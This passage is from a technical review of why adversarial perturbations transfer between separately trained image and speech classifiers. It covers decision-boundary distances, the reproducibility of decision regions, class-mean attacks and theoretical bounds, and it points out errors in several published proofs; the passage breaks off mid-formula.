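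These directions provide a different kind of evidence from those that GAAS finds. In a linear classifier with ten classes, only nine independent directions affect which class wins, so such a search could find at most nine. Finding 50 requires a decision boundary that curves around the image. Paiton and colleagues found more curvature within these subspaces than within random ones. The second-order search in the 2017 paper found no adversarial direction perpendicular to the gradient, but it used a single local approximation, while the later method follows the network's actual output.

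The search found far fewer directions on MNIST, with fewer than 30 for more than 95% of the digits. In subspaces made from the first six directions, about 90% of random mixtures reached the boundary only outside the permitted pixel range. A continuous region of adversarial digits may therefore include many points that are not valid images.

These results don't measure whether networks share adversarial directions. Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks from five random seeds and found similar distances and numbers of directions, but they did not compare the directions themselves. Two CIFAR-10 networks could each have 50 close directions and share none of them, because a 3,072-dimensional space has room for 100 perpendicular directions.

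### Class regions that fill the input space

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measures the size of a whole class region, defined as all the inputs to which a network assigns a given label with a probability above 0.9. The researchers, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen label with that confidence. They then estimated the dimension of the resulting set of images with the participation ratio,

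(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of inputs and the λs are the variances along the principal components. If the points vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 2. If one of the two variances is three times the other, it is 1.6.

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the class regions had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a single class had a dimension of about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250. The paper argues that adversarial examples exist because a region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost any image. In a simplified model that treats the region as an ellipsoid, the typical distance from a random point to the region falls from about 22 to about 7 as the region's dimension rises from a few to 3,072.

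The participation ratio measures how widely the points spread, not how solidly they fill the space, so a thin curve that winds through every direction can have a high ratio. The starting points were also random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions, so moving each point a short distance would keep the ratio high. A second estimator, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave a dimension of at least 500, compared with about 20 for photographs.

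Like the work by Paiton and colleagues, the study examines one network at a time, and high-dimensional regions do not necessarily overlap. Within a single network, the "cat" and "dog" regions each have about 3,060 dimensions, yet they share no images, because the network cannot give both classes a probability above 0.9 for the same image. Two flat subspaces of 3,060 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space would have to share at least 3,048 dimensions, but class regions are not flat subspaces.

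## How far apart the boundaries of separately trained models lie

A perturbation that crosses the source model's decision boundary may need to be larger to cross the target model's. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the two boundaries.

### Three directions from an input

The minimum distance is how far an input must move in a chosen direction before a model changes its label. The inter-boundary distance is the absolute difference between two models' minimum distances in that direction. The direction usually comes from the source model, so the inter-boundary distance, unlike cosine similarity, can change when the two models swap roles.

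Tramèr and colleagues measured both distances in three directions:

- The legitimate direction points from the input to the nearest test input of another class.
- The adversarial direction points to an adversarial example, which they computed on the source model with an l2 budget of 5.
- The random direction points to an input drawn at random from the whole input space, provided that the source model gives it a different label from the original.

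They trained a logistic regression, an SVM and a fully connected neural network on MNIST, and used each as the source against all three types of target. In each direction, they moved the input 0.05 units at a time until the label changed, then averaged the distances over the test set.

The source model's boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and furthest in the random one, which fits the observation that random noise rarely fools a classifier. For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance to the source's boundary in all three directions. For example, a digit had to move about 4 units towards the nearest digit of another class before logistic regression changed its answer, and the other models' boundaries were on average less than 1 unit from that point.

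The pattern was the same for DREBIN's Android applications and for distances measured in the l1 norm. For DREBIN, they let the yes/no features take fractional values because rounding would have made the steps too coarse. Most of the boundary points therefore do not correspond to any possible application, so the measurement shows where the models' boundaries lie but not whether an attacker could build malware at those points.

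The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the SVM was the source. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because their SVM uses a "one-vs-rest" strategy, in which a separate classifier for each digit learns to tell that digit from the other nine. This changes the optimisation problem that an attacker solves. For instance, an attack might lower the correct digit's score without moving towards any particular wrong digit, and end up where other models still classify the image correctly. The results of Demontis and colleagues support this explanation. Their task had only two digits, so the strategy made no difference, and their strongly regularised linear SVM was the best source.

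### Crossing both boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues measured the boundaries of two undefended neural networks, a source and a target. In the adversarial direction, the mean distance to the source's boundary was 1.64, and the mean gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. When they replaced the target with an adversarially trained network, which had seen perturbed digits during training, the mean gap rose to 0.63.

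| | Undefended target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to the source's boundary | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Mean gap between the boundaries | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Sum | 1.96 | 2.27 |
| Extra length needed to cross both | 20% | 38% |
| Budget left over, out of 5 | 3.04 | 2.73 |

A perturbation that uses the whole budget of 5 is more than twice as long as either sum, so on average it passes well beyond both boundaries. One that stops just past the source's boundary may fall short of the target's. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations transferred badly, but transferred much better when stretched.

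The sum of the source's distance and the gap is a cautious estimate, because the gap is an absolute difference and the target's boundary may be nearer than the source's. If the source changes its label after 1.6 units and the target after 1.3, the gap is 0.3 and the sum is 1.9, although 1.6 units are enough to fool both. The target's mean distance could therefore be anywhere from 1.32 to 1.96 for the undefended network, and from 1.01 to 2.27 for the adversarially trained one.

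The mean distances also limit how many digits can fail to reach the target's boundary within the attack's budget of 5. Distances cannot be negative, so if the undefended target's mean distance is at most 1.96, no more than 1.96/5, or 39%, of the digits can have a distance above 5. At least 61% must therefore reach its boundary within the budget, and at least 55% must reach the adversarially trained target's. The true shares are probably much higher. A similar pair of undefended networks had a transfer rate of 94% in the test of shared directions. A digit that crosses the boundary within the budget may still be classified correctly at a distance of 5, because the label can change back further along the line, as it did for ResNet-152 in Liu and colleagues' ImageNet example.

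A gap of 0.32 may also be typical only of models that learn from the same images. Szegedy and colleagues trained network C on a different half of MNIST from network A, and C resisted 57% of A's perturbations even when they were stretched to a length of 2.8. The smallest perturbations that fooled A had a length of about 1.7, so the gap between A and C was probably greater than 1 for most digits. Network B, which shared A's training images, resisted only 2% of the stretched perturbations. The two studies used different attacks, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the training data affect where the boundary lies.

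### What adversarial training moved

In 2017, adversarially trained networks often resisted white-box attacks but not perturbations from undefended networks. The small gap of 0.63 could explain why. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adversarial training left the boundary in roughly the same place but damaged the gradient that attackers use to find it, an effect called gradient masking. Attackers could still find almost the same boundary by using the intact gradient of an undefended network.

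Many early versions of adversarial training used perturbations from a single gradient step. Later, stronger versions use iterative attacks, which are less likely to fail because of masked gradients. Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with networks adversarially trained at an l2 budget of 0.5. Their accuracy figures imply the following counts for 100 test images that both networks classify correctly.

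| Distance (l2) | Images whose nearest boundary is further away, ordinary network | Same, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

The median distance was just over 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. In the 2017 experiment, by contrast, the adversarially trained network's boundary was at most 38% further away than the undefended source's. The two experiments used different datasets and directions, so their results are not directly comparable, but the gap is so large that the choice of dataset is unlikely to explain it.

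The distance to the nearest boundary also limits transfer. A perturbation from another model cannot fool the target if it is shorter than the target's minimum distance, however well the two models' gradients align. Perturbations of length 0.5 or less, from any source, could fool the adversarially trained network on at most 28 of the 100 images. This limit assumes that the optimiser found the nearest boundary point for each image, and could be higher if the optimiser missed closer points.

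Adversarial training also made the boundaries flatter, both near adversarial examples and between ordinary test images. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did. Networks trained in the same way can still have boundaries in different places, since two boundaries can be equally far from an image in different directions.

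Two models' boundaries may lie close together and still separate an image from different classes. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes two similarly accurate CIFAR-10 networks that arranged the classes differently in their two-dimensional internal representations. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. A small change to an image of a truck might therefore make the first network label it a ship and the second label it a horse. This could help to explain why attacks aimed at a particular wrong label transfer much less often than attacks for which any wrong label will do.

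### Planes through three photographs

The gap measures the distance between two boundaries along one line at a time. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) compares larger areas. It takes three random CIFAR-10 training images and records the label each network gives to points on the plane through them. The sampled region contains blends of the three images and extends slightly beyond them.

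They chose planes through real images because regions far from such images are uninformative. They prove that a network whose output changes smoothly gives nearly the same output on almost all images of random pixels. In their plots, DenseNet labelled such images "bird", while a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, labelled them "frog" or "automobile". If MNIST models behave in the same way, the distances that Tramèr and colleagues measured in the random direction mostly reflect how far a digit must move before a model gives its default answer for noise.

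Somepalli and colleagues sampled 500 sets of three images and tested 2,500 points on the plane through each set. The reproducibility score is the share of these points to which two networks give the same label. If a plane contained only three labels in equal amounts, two networks that guessed independently among them would agree on about a third of the points, so a score of 67% would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

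They retrained each architecture from different random starting weights. The next table gives the scores between training runs for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard training method, with and without sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. MLP-Mixer is an image network that uses neither convolutions nor the attention used in transformers.

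| Architecture | Test accuracy, SGD | Reproducibility score, SGD | Reproducibility score, SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| VGG-19 | 93.1% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| ViT | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.2% |

Higher accuracy did not always mean better reproducibility. The ViT was less accurate than MLP-Mixer, but its boundaries changed less between runs.

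The convolutional networks, which included ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, also reproduced one another's regions well. The regions of the ViT, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed substantially from those of the convolutional networks and from each other. Skip connections, which Jalwana and colleagues suspected of helping perturbations transfer, had little effect on the shape of the regions. Wider convolutional networks had more reproducible regions, and the widest network, a WideResNet, had the highest score.

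Width mattered most when the training labels contained errors. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and varied the width of ResNet-18 from 1 to 64, where 64 is the standard size. At a width of about 10, the network was just large enough to fit most of the training set. Its test error peaked, and its decision regions broke into many small fragments that moved from one training run to the next. At width 64, the boundaries were smooth and reproducible again. Changing the training sample while keeping the starting weights fixed had a similar effect. Adversarial examples from a source model near a width of 10 would probably transfer badly, as those from unstable source models did in Demontis and colleagues' experiments.

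A network can also learn another network's boundary directly through distillation, in which a student network trains on a teacher's outputs. Almost every student agreed with its teacher on more of the plane than did a normally trained network with the same architecture and starting weights. An attacker who trains a substitute on a commercial system's answers does something similar, which may bring the substitute's boundary closer to the system's and help perturbations transfer.

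These scores measure the boundaries at a much coarser scale than that of an adversarial attack. Two CIFAR-10 photographs that differ by 0.25 per pixel (root-mean-square) are about 14 units apart. If the 2,500 points form a 50 × 50 grid, neighbouring points on the plane are about 0.3 units apart, but an ordinary network's nearest boundary is usually less than 0.25 units from an image. The planes also rarely contain the direction of that nearest boundary. Two networks could therefore have a high reproducibility score and still differ in the directions that matter to an attacker.

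### Agreement on test images

Researchers more often compare models by their predictions on ordinary test images. Klabunde and colleagues call this functional similarity in their survey and distinguish it from representational similarity, which compares internal activations. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) describes "churn", in which two trained models give different predictions for the same test input. Churn can come from differences in the starting weights, the sample or order of the training data, or even how graphics processors divide up the work.

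Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification*, define the distance between two classifiers as the probability that they give different labels to an input from a given distribution. A classifier's distance from a perfect one is its error rate. They prove that this distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ disagree on a fraction of inputs between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂.

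Pairs of models agreed more often on test images than on the planes in the previous experiment. Two ResNet-18s with an error rate of 4.7% each can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images, so they agree on at least 90.6%. On the planes between training images, they agreed on only 83.7% of points. Two VGG-19s agreed on at least 86.3% of test images, but on 80.9% of points on the planes.

The same bounds cast doubt on Somepalli and colleagues' example of ResNet-18 and ViT, which they say make similar predictions on test data but have dramatically different boundaries. Given the accuracies in their table, the two networks must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images. The repeated runs of ResNet-18 are better evidence that agreement is lower between test images than on them.

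Two models can agree on every test image and still disagree in the space between the images, because a model's prediction depends only on which side of its boundary an image is on. Suppose that every image in one class is at −1 on a line and every image in the other class is at 1. A model with its boundary at 0.9 and a model with its boundary at −0.9 both classify every image correctly, but they disagree on 90% of the interval between the classes. An attack that moves an image from 1 to 0.8 fools the first model but not the second, whose boundary is 1.8 units further away.

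Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also show that a model's accuracy does not determine where its boundary lies. High accuracy alone therefore does not imply the small gaps between boundaries that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST.

Measured agreement between models also depends on the inputs used. Wu, Huang and colleagues illustrate this with three tiny networks that classify points in a square. The first and third networks disagreed on 14% of points concentrated near the centre and 8% of points spread evenly over the square. The first and second had much more similar weights, yet they disagreed on 85% of the concentrated points and 91% of the evenly spread ones. Adversarial examples have their own distribution, which depends on the source model and the attack, so the disagreement rate on ordinary photographs may be a poor predictor of the rate on adversarial examples.

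## Handwritten 3s and 7s: when transfer is guaranteed and when it fails

Two accurate models can have different decision boundaries but may still be vulnerable to the same perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues hypothesized that if two models have low error on a task and both are easy to fool, adversarial examples made for one will transfer to the other. If this were true, keeping a vulnerable model's parameters secret would not protect it. They proved a restricted version of the hypothesis and tested it on handwritten 3s and 7s, then altered the digits to create a case in which the hypothesis fails.

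### An attack computed from the data alone

The proof uses a perturbation that needs no source model. Give one digit the label +1 and the other −1, and let δ be half the difference between the average image of the +1 class and the average image of the −1 class. To attack an image with label y, move it a distance ε towards the other class:

r = −ε y δ / ‖δ‖₂.

For a linear classifier f(x) = w · x + b, the product y f(x) is positive when the answer is correct. If the two classes are equally common, the offset b cancels and the average of y f(x) over the data is exactly w · δ. Moving every image by −yδ lowers every y f(x) by w · δ, so this step, of length ‖δ‖₂, brings the average to zero for any weights.

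When y f(x) averages zero, the classifier gets some images wrong or leaves them on the boundary, but the average does not determine how many. For example, if 90 images have a y f(x) of 1 and the other 10 have −9, the average is zero but the error rate is only 10%.

The class-mean perturbation is usually longer than the best perturbation for any particular linear model. Δ is the cosine between w and δ, which is also the cosine of the tilt angle that Tanay and Griffin measured. The average distance from an image to the boundary, with misclassified images given negative distances, is Δ‖δ‖₂. When Δ is 0.55, the class-mean step is about 1.8 times as long as the average step needed along the model's own gradient.

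### From pixels to features

To cover other models, Tramèr and colleagues write each one as f(x) = w · φ(x) + b, where φ is a fixed function that turns an image into a list of features. For a quadratic classifier, the features include the products of pairs of pixels. For a neural network, they are the activations just before the final layer. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the two classes' average features, and let Δ now be the cosine between w and δ_φ.

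The proof needs two conditions. The final weights must align with the class-mean difference in feature space, so Δ must be positive and much larger than the model's error rate. The feature map must also roughly preserve the shift made to the image. To measure this, they split the resulting change in the features into two parts,

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α δ_φ + β δ_φ^⊥,

where δ_φ^⊥ is perpendicular to δ_φ and has the same length. The feature map is "pseudo-linear" for this perturbation if the useful part, −yα, is large and the sideways part, |β|, is small. The theorem states that the perturbation fools the model with non-zero probability if

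mean of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × mean of |β|.

The 1 is the shift that brings the average of y f(x) to zero. The other term covers the worst case, where the sideways movement pushes the model back towards the correct answer.

The factor (1 − Δ)/Δ is too small, however. A weight vector whose cosine with δ_φ is Δ can have a cosine of up to √(1 − Δ²) with a direction perpendicular to δ_φ, but the proof uses 1 − Δ. The factor should be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ, which is 1.69 instead of 0.96 at Δ = 0.51.

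### Four models at a perturbation size of 4

Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of model to tell 3s from 7s and perturbed the images by an l2 distance of 4, a root-mean-square change of 0.14 per pixel. Some of the altered images showed a faint trace of the other digit, but a person could still read them easily.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Δ | Meets the published pseudo-linearity condition |
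|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

All four models had final weights aligned with the class-mean difference. The convolutional network had the highest Δ, so its greater resistance must come from its feature map, which preserved the shift less faithfully. It still misclassified 24% of the images, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

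The corrected factor does not affect the linear model, because its features are the pixels themselves and β is therefore zero. The quadratic model and the fully connected network might not meet the stricter condition. Tramèr and colleagues do not report α and β, so readers cannot check this from the table, but the measured drops in accuracy do not depend on the theorem.

The attack also worked on other tasks. With all ten digits, moving each pixel by 0.3 according to the sign of the difference between two class averages reduced accuracy to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. On DREBIN, changing fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features on average reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

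Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples will transfer between any accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers for 3s and 7s. Their argument shows that one perturbation fools both models, which differs slightly from the hypothesis. An attacker with only a source model would normally follow its gradient, which may not point along the class means. In the boundary-tilting example, a short step along model B's gradient fools B but not C, and only the longer step along the class means fools both.

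### Two pixels that stop transfer

On the ordinary 3s and 7s, this difference did not matter much. A linear and a quadratic model each reached over 98% accuracy, and fast-gradient perturbations of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues then allowed pixels to take negative values and added a pattern to two pixels near the centre of every image. In a 3, the two pixels had opposite signs. In a 7, they had the same sign. This is an "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern, since neither pixel is informative without the other. With pixel values of 1 and −1, the possibilities are:

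| One centre pixel | The other centre pixel | Product | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

If the four rows are equally common, any weighted sum of the two pixels averages zero for both 3s and 7s. A linear model therefore gains nothing from these pixels and has to rely on the strokes of the digit. A quadratic model includes the product of the two pixels as a feature, and the sign of that product identifies the digit perfectly.

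Both models remained easy to fool, but with different perturbations. A fast-gradient step on the linear model changes the strokes and hardly touches the centre pixels, so the product keeps its sign and the quadratic model still classifies the image correctly. An attacker can fool the quadratic model by changing the sign of one centre pixel, to which the linear model gives almost no weight. Tramèr and colleagues describe flipping the signs of both centre pixels, but that would leave the product unchanged, so the attack must flip only one. With the values in the table, that takes a change of just over 1.

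The class-mean perturbation fails on the quadratic model for the same reason. The centre pixels have the same average in both classes, so δ is zero there and the perturbation does not change the product. The quadratic model's weights can still align well with δ_φ, because the product differs greatly between the classes, but shifting an image along δ barely moves its features along δ_φ.

An attacker who knows both models can fool both by combining the two changes. The changes affect different pixels, so they are perpendicular, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the combined change. If fooling the linear model takes a change of length 3 and fooling the quadratic model takes one of length 1, the combined change has a length of about 3.2.

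The experiment disproves the hypothesis as a general claim, because both models used the same inputs and were accurate and vulnerable. It does not show that such cases are common, because the product of the centre pixels is an unusually good non-robust feature that the researchers inserted by hand. They leave open whether any real dataset has a similar property.

### Directions that provably transfer

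Charles and colleagues looked for guarantees that do not depend on the class means. Their basic result is that the widest-margin direction w* is adversarial for every linear classifier that labels the training set correctly, but this result gives no single limit on the step size that holds for all of these classifiers.

Suppose the training set has +1 points at (1, 0) and (1, 10) and a −1 point at (−1, 0). The widest-margin boundary is the vertical axis, so w* points along the first coordinate. A classifier with the score 0.1x₁ + x₂ also labels all three points correctly. An attacker moving along the first coordinate must go more than 101 units to change its answer at (1, 10). With the score 0.01x₁ + x₂, the distance is 1,001. This example contradicts a remark by Charles and colleagues that a single step length works for every classifier that labels the training set correctly and every training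 point. Their theorem does guarantee that a step just longer than the widest margin, 1 in this example, fools each classifier on at least one training point.

Their result for separate training sets allows the classifiers to make some mistakes. It assumes two independent samples of n examples from the same distribution, with no input longer than R, and two linear classifiers without offsets. The other assumptions are:

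- The length of each weight vector is at most B.
- The two training procedures are independent of each other.
- Each classifier gives at least a share 1 − ρ of its own training points the correct sign with a score of at least 1 in size.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/n², there is a set S of training points that contains at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points from each sample, and a single direction that is adversarial for both classifiers at every point in S. The proof first shows that each classifier probably gets most of the other's training points right. It takes S to be the points that both label correctly and applies the basic result to S.

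With 10,000 training points, a ρ of 0.05 and a BR of 10, the formula guarantees about 5,800 points from each sample. With a BR of 40, it guarantees none. A confident point lies at least 1/B from the boundary, so BR is the length of the longest input divided by that distance. The guarantee is thus weakest for classifiers whose boundaries pass close to the data, which are the easiest to fool. If BR is 100, a guarantee for any points requires more than 45,000 training points, even when ρ is zero.

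Charles and colleagues also prove a result for two-layer ReLU networks. It applies only if the output weights are all non-negative and the network labels an input +1 when its output exceeds a positive threshold. The region labelled −1 is then convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For every such network that fits the training data, the direction from any −1 training example to any +1 training example is adversarial at every −1 input the network classifies correctly.

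The proof relies on the network's −1 region being convex. If any input in that region could move forever in the direction from the −1 example to the +1 example without leaving, every other point in the region could too, including the −1 example. But the −1 example eventually reaches the +1 example, which the network labels +1, so every input in the region must eventually leave it. The same argument works for linear classifiers, so moving −1 inputs far enough in this one direction fools both kinds of model. The proof gives no guarantee for +1 inputs, and it does not cover ordinary networks, which have output weights of both signs.

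The widest-margin direction of a linear classifier need not fool these ReLU networks. Put +1 points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a −1 point at (0, −1). The widest-margin direction is straight up. A ReLU network that answers +1 whenever x₁ is above 0.5 or below −0.5 also labels all three points correctly, but no upward step from (0, −1) changes its answer. (The network printed in the paper's appendix labels all three points −1, so it does not work as an example.)

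Charles and colleagues trained 50 linear SVMs and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 random MNIST images, and attacked them with an iterative sign method. Perturbations transferred well among the SVMs and among the networks. Those made for networks also fooled the SVMs much more often than random noise did, but those made for SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. Demontis and colleagues, by contrast, found that a linear SVM was their best source. Regularisation may explain part of the difference, since a weakly regularised SVM was a much poorer source in the Demontis experiments.

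### Networks that learn the class means

Neither proof explains why training would lead a deep network to a shared weakness. A later theorem does so for one kind of data. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study inputs that form k clusters in d dimensions, where all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. They train a two-layer ReLU network of any width, with output weights of either sign, by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

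If the training set is large enough to include every cluster and the network fits it closely, the network generalises well. But with high probability a single vector, added or subtracted according to the label, changes its prediction on almost every test input. The same vector works for every network that gradient flow could converge to. It points along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. This is the class-mean direction when the two labels have the same number of clusters. The vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/k) if each label has a fixed share of the clusters.

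Suppose the inputs have a million dimensions and form 1,600 tight clusters with perpendicular centres. The centres are about 1,414 apart, and √(d/k) is 25. Frei and colleagues also construct a robust network with one ReLU unit per cluster, and an input at a cluster's centre would have to move about 500 to change that network's prediction. A robust solution therefore exists, but gradient flow does not find it. In the robust network, an input activates only the unit for its own cluster. The trained networks respond to changes along all k centres at once, so small changes along each centre add up, much as small changes to each pixel do in a linear model.

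*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for ReLU networks whose units align with the class means, and conjectures that with a modified activation function, gradient flow would instead reach a robust network. If so, two accurate networks trained on the same clusters could differ in whether they have the class-mean weakness.

### Speech recognisers that did not share attacks

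Speech recognition appeared to provide a natural counterexample to transfer. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) describes tests on speech recognisers that differed only in random seed. None of thousands of altered recordings made a second recogniser produce the transcript the attacker had chosen. The attacks failed even between recognisers trained with the same seed, which the paper attributes to remaining randomness in training.

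These attacks were targeted, while the hypothesis of Tramèr and colleagues concerns any wrong answer. Targeted attacks also rarely transferred between Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks, though untargeted ones did. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) offers a different explanation, that the perturbations overfitted their source model. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that used a model of random noise to make its recordings more robust and transferred to a commercial recogniser. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) later reported targeted examples that transfer to recognisers pretrained with self-supervision, a method that learns from unlabelled data. The speech results are therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, though they show that training two models on the same data does not ensure that every kind of attack transfers.

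### What the hypothesis needs

The hypothesis holds only if the two models respond to the same changes in the input and the perturbation is long enough to cross both boundaries. Models that are accurate and vulnerable can still fail either condition. The XOR digits violate the first, and tilted linear classifiers such as B and C can violate the second.

An attacker can sometimes create the missing similarity by training a close copy of the vulnerable model, as Tramèr and colleagues note. On the XOR digits, a linear copy would not be enough, because the copy would need to use the product of the two centre pixels.

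## Bounds on transfer from gradient similarity and smoothness

The cosine similarity between two models' gradients at the original input is informative only for small steps. The first-order formula treats the target's loss as linear over the whole step, but on ImageNet photographs the loss curves considerably. A limit on the curvature turns the formula into a guaranteed bound on the change in loss.

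A model is β-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most β times the distance between any two inputs. A small β means a smooth model, and a linear score has a β of zero. If the attacker takes a step δ of length ε along the source's gradient g, and h is the gradient of a β-smooth target, the target's loss rises by at least

ε cos(g, h) ‖h‖₂ − βε²/2.

The first term is the first-order rise. The second is the most that curvature can subtract from it, because the gradient changes by at most βt over a distance t, which adds up to at most βε²/2 over the whole step. Curvature can also help the attacker by up to the same amount. The table uses a target gradient of length 1, a cosine of 0.3 and a budget of 0.5.

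| β | Smallest possible rise | First-order estimate | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.275 |
| 2 | −0.1 (no guarantee) | 0.15 | 0.4 |

The cosine predicts the rise closely for the smoothest target and poorly for the roughest.

The guaranteed rise grows with the budget up to cos(g, h)‖h‖₂/β, then shrinks to zero at twice that budget. If β and ‖h‖₂ are both 1 and the cosine is 0.3, the guarantee peaks at a rise of 0.045 with a budget of 0.3 and disappears at 0.6. The peak is proportional to the square of the cosine, so halving the cosine quarters the peak. Attacks with larger budgets often still succeed, but the cosine at the starting point no longer explains why.

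Only the target's smoothness appears in this estimate, because a single step uses the source's gradient once. An iterative attack recomputes that gradient at each step. If the source is smooth, the later gradients stay close to g and the attack keeps roughly its original direction. On a rough source, the attack follows changes in the gradient that the target may not share.

### Two theorems on the probability of transfer

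Two models can have perpendicular gradients and still share almost the same decision boundary. For example, one boundary could be a zigzag of short lines that slope up and down at 45 degrees, and the other could be the same zigzag shifted sideways by half a tooth. Wherever one slopes up, the other slopes down, so they are perpendicular almost everywhere. The gap between them is at most the height of a tooth, which can be arbitrarily small. Smoothness rules out such pairs, because tiny teeth require the gradient to turn sharply over tiny distances. *TRS* uses this kind of example to argue that low transfer requires both low cosine similarity between gradients and smoothness, and then proves lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer.

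The lower bound assumes that both models are β-smooth and that the attacker has an l2 budget of ε. Its other quantities are:

- α, the largest probability that the attack fails on the source.
- ηₛ and ηₜ, the error rates of the source and the target on unaltered inputs.
- Sₘᵢₙ, the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels.
- cₛ, a distance such that any successful attack on the source must move at least this far along the source's gradient.
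- cₜ, a distance such that any attack that moves at least this far along the target's gradient must succeed on the target.

For one image, the distance for the source is its lowest loss on any wrong label after the attack, minus its loss on the true label before the attack, minus βε²/2, all divided by the length of its gradient. The bound uses the smallest such value over all images as cₛ. For cₜ, βε²/2 is added instead of subtracted, and the bound uses the largest value. For an attack that aims for any wrong answer, the probability of transfer is then at least

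(1 − α) − (ηₛ + ηₜ) − [ε(1 + α) − cₛ(1 − α)]/(ε − cₜ) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε − cₜ)] √(2 − 2Sₘᵢₙ).

In the proof, transfer can fail in four ways. The source or the target may misclassify the original input, or the attack may fail on the source or on the target. The first three have probabilities of at most ηₛ, ηₜ and α. The bound on the fourth relies on the fact that two unit vectors with cosine similarity S are √(2 − 2S) apart, so a step of length ε moves at most ε√(2 − 2S) less along the target's gradient than along the source's. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be much larger than its average, converts this into a bound on the probability of the fourth failure.

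*TRS* summarises the result as C − k√(1 − Sₘᵢₙ), with C and k both positive, so that a higher cosine guarantees more transfer. But C is not positive in the intended case, where cₛ and cₜ are small. If both are zero, C equals −2α − ηₛ − ηₜ.

The two linear models in the earlier map example show what happens. The source's boundary is 1 unit from the input, the target's is 1.2 units away, and their gradients are 30 degrees apart. A step of 1.5 units along the source's gradient fools both. If the loss is −y f(x) and both weight vectors have length 1, cₛ is 0.5 and cₜ is 1.1. With no errors and a successful attack, the bound is

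(cₛ − cₜ − ε√(2 − 2S)) / (ε − cₜ) = (0.5 − 1.1 − 0.78) / 0.4 ≈ −3.5.

A negative lower bound on a probability carries no information. The bound becomes useful if the source's boundary is 1.4 units away and the target's is 0.2. It then guarantees a transfer probability of at least 59%, although transfer is actually certain.

The bound can be positive only if cₛ − cₜ is greater than ε√(2 − 2Sₘᵢₙ). A model and its exact copy never meet this condition. Their gradients have a cosine similarity of 1, so the right-hand side is zero. But cₛ is the smallest and cₜ the largest of nearly the same set of values, so cₛ − cₜ cannot be positive. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for this pair, even though transfer between them is perfect. The bound for targeted attacks has the same problem.

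When the condition does hold, Markov's inequality is unnecessary because any step that fools the source moves far enough along the target's gradient to fool the target too. The probability of transfer is therefore at least 1 − α − ηₛ − ηₜ. If Sₘᵢₙ is 0.5 or less, the condition also requires cₜ to be negative. For every image, the target must then be more confident in some wrong label after the attack than it was in the right label before it, which nearly amounts to assuming that the attack transfers.

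### The upper bound

The upper bound uses four more quantities. Sₘₐₓ is the largest cosine between the gradients, B is the greatest length that either gradient can have, and Jₘᵢₙ is the smallest loss that either model gives to a wrong label on any input. The average losses of the two models on unaltered inputs are ξₛ and ξₜ. The probability of transfer is at most

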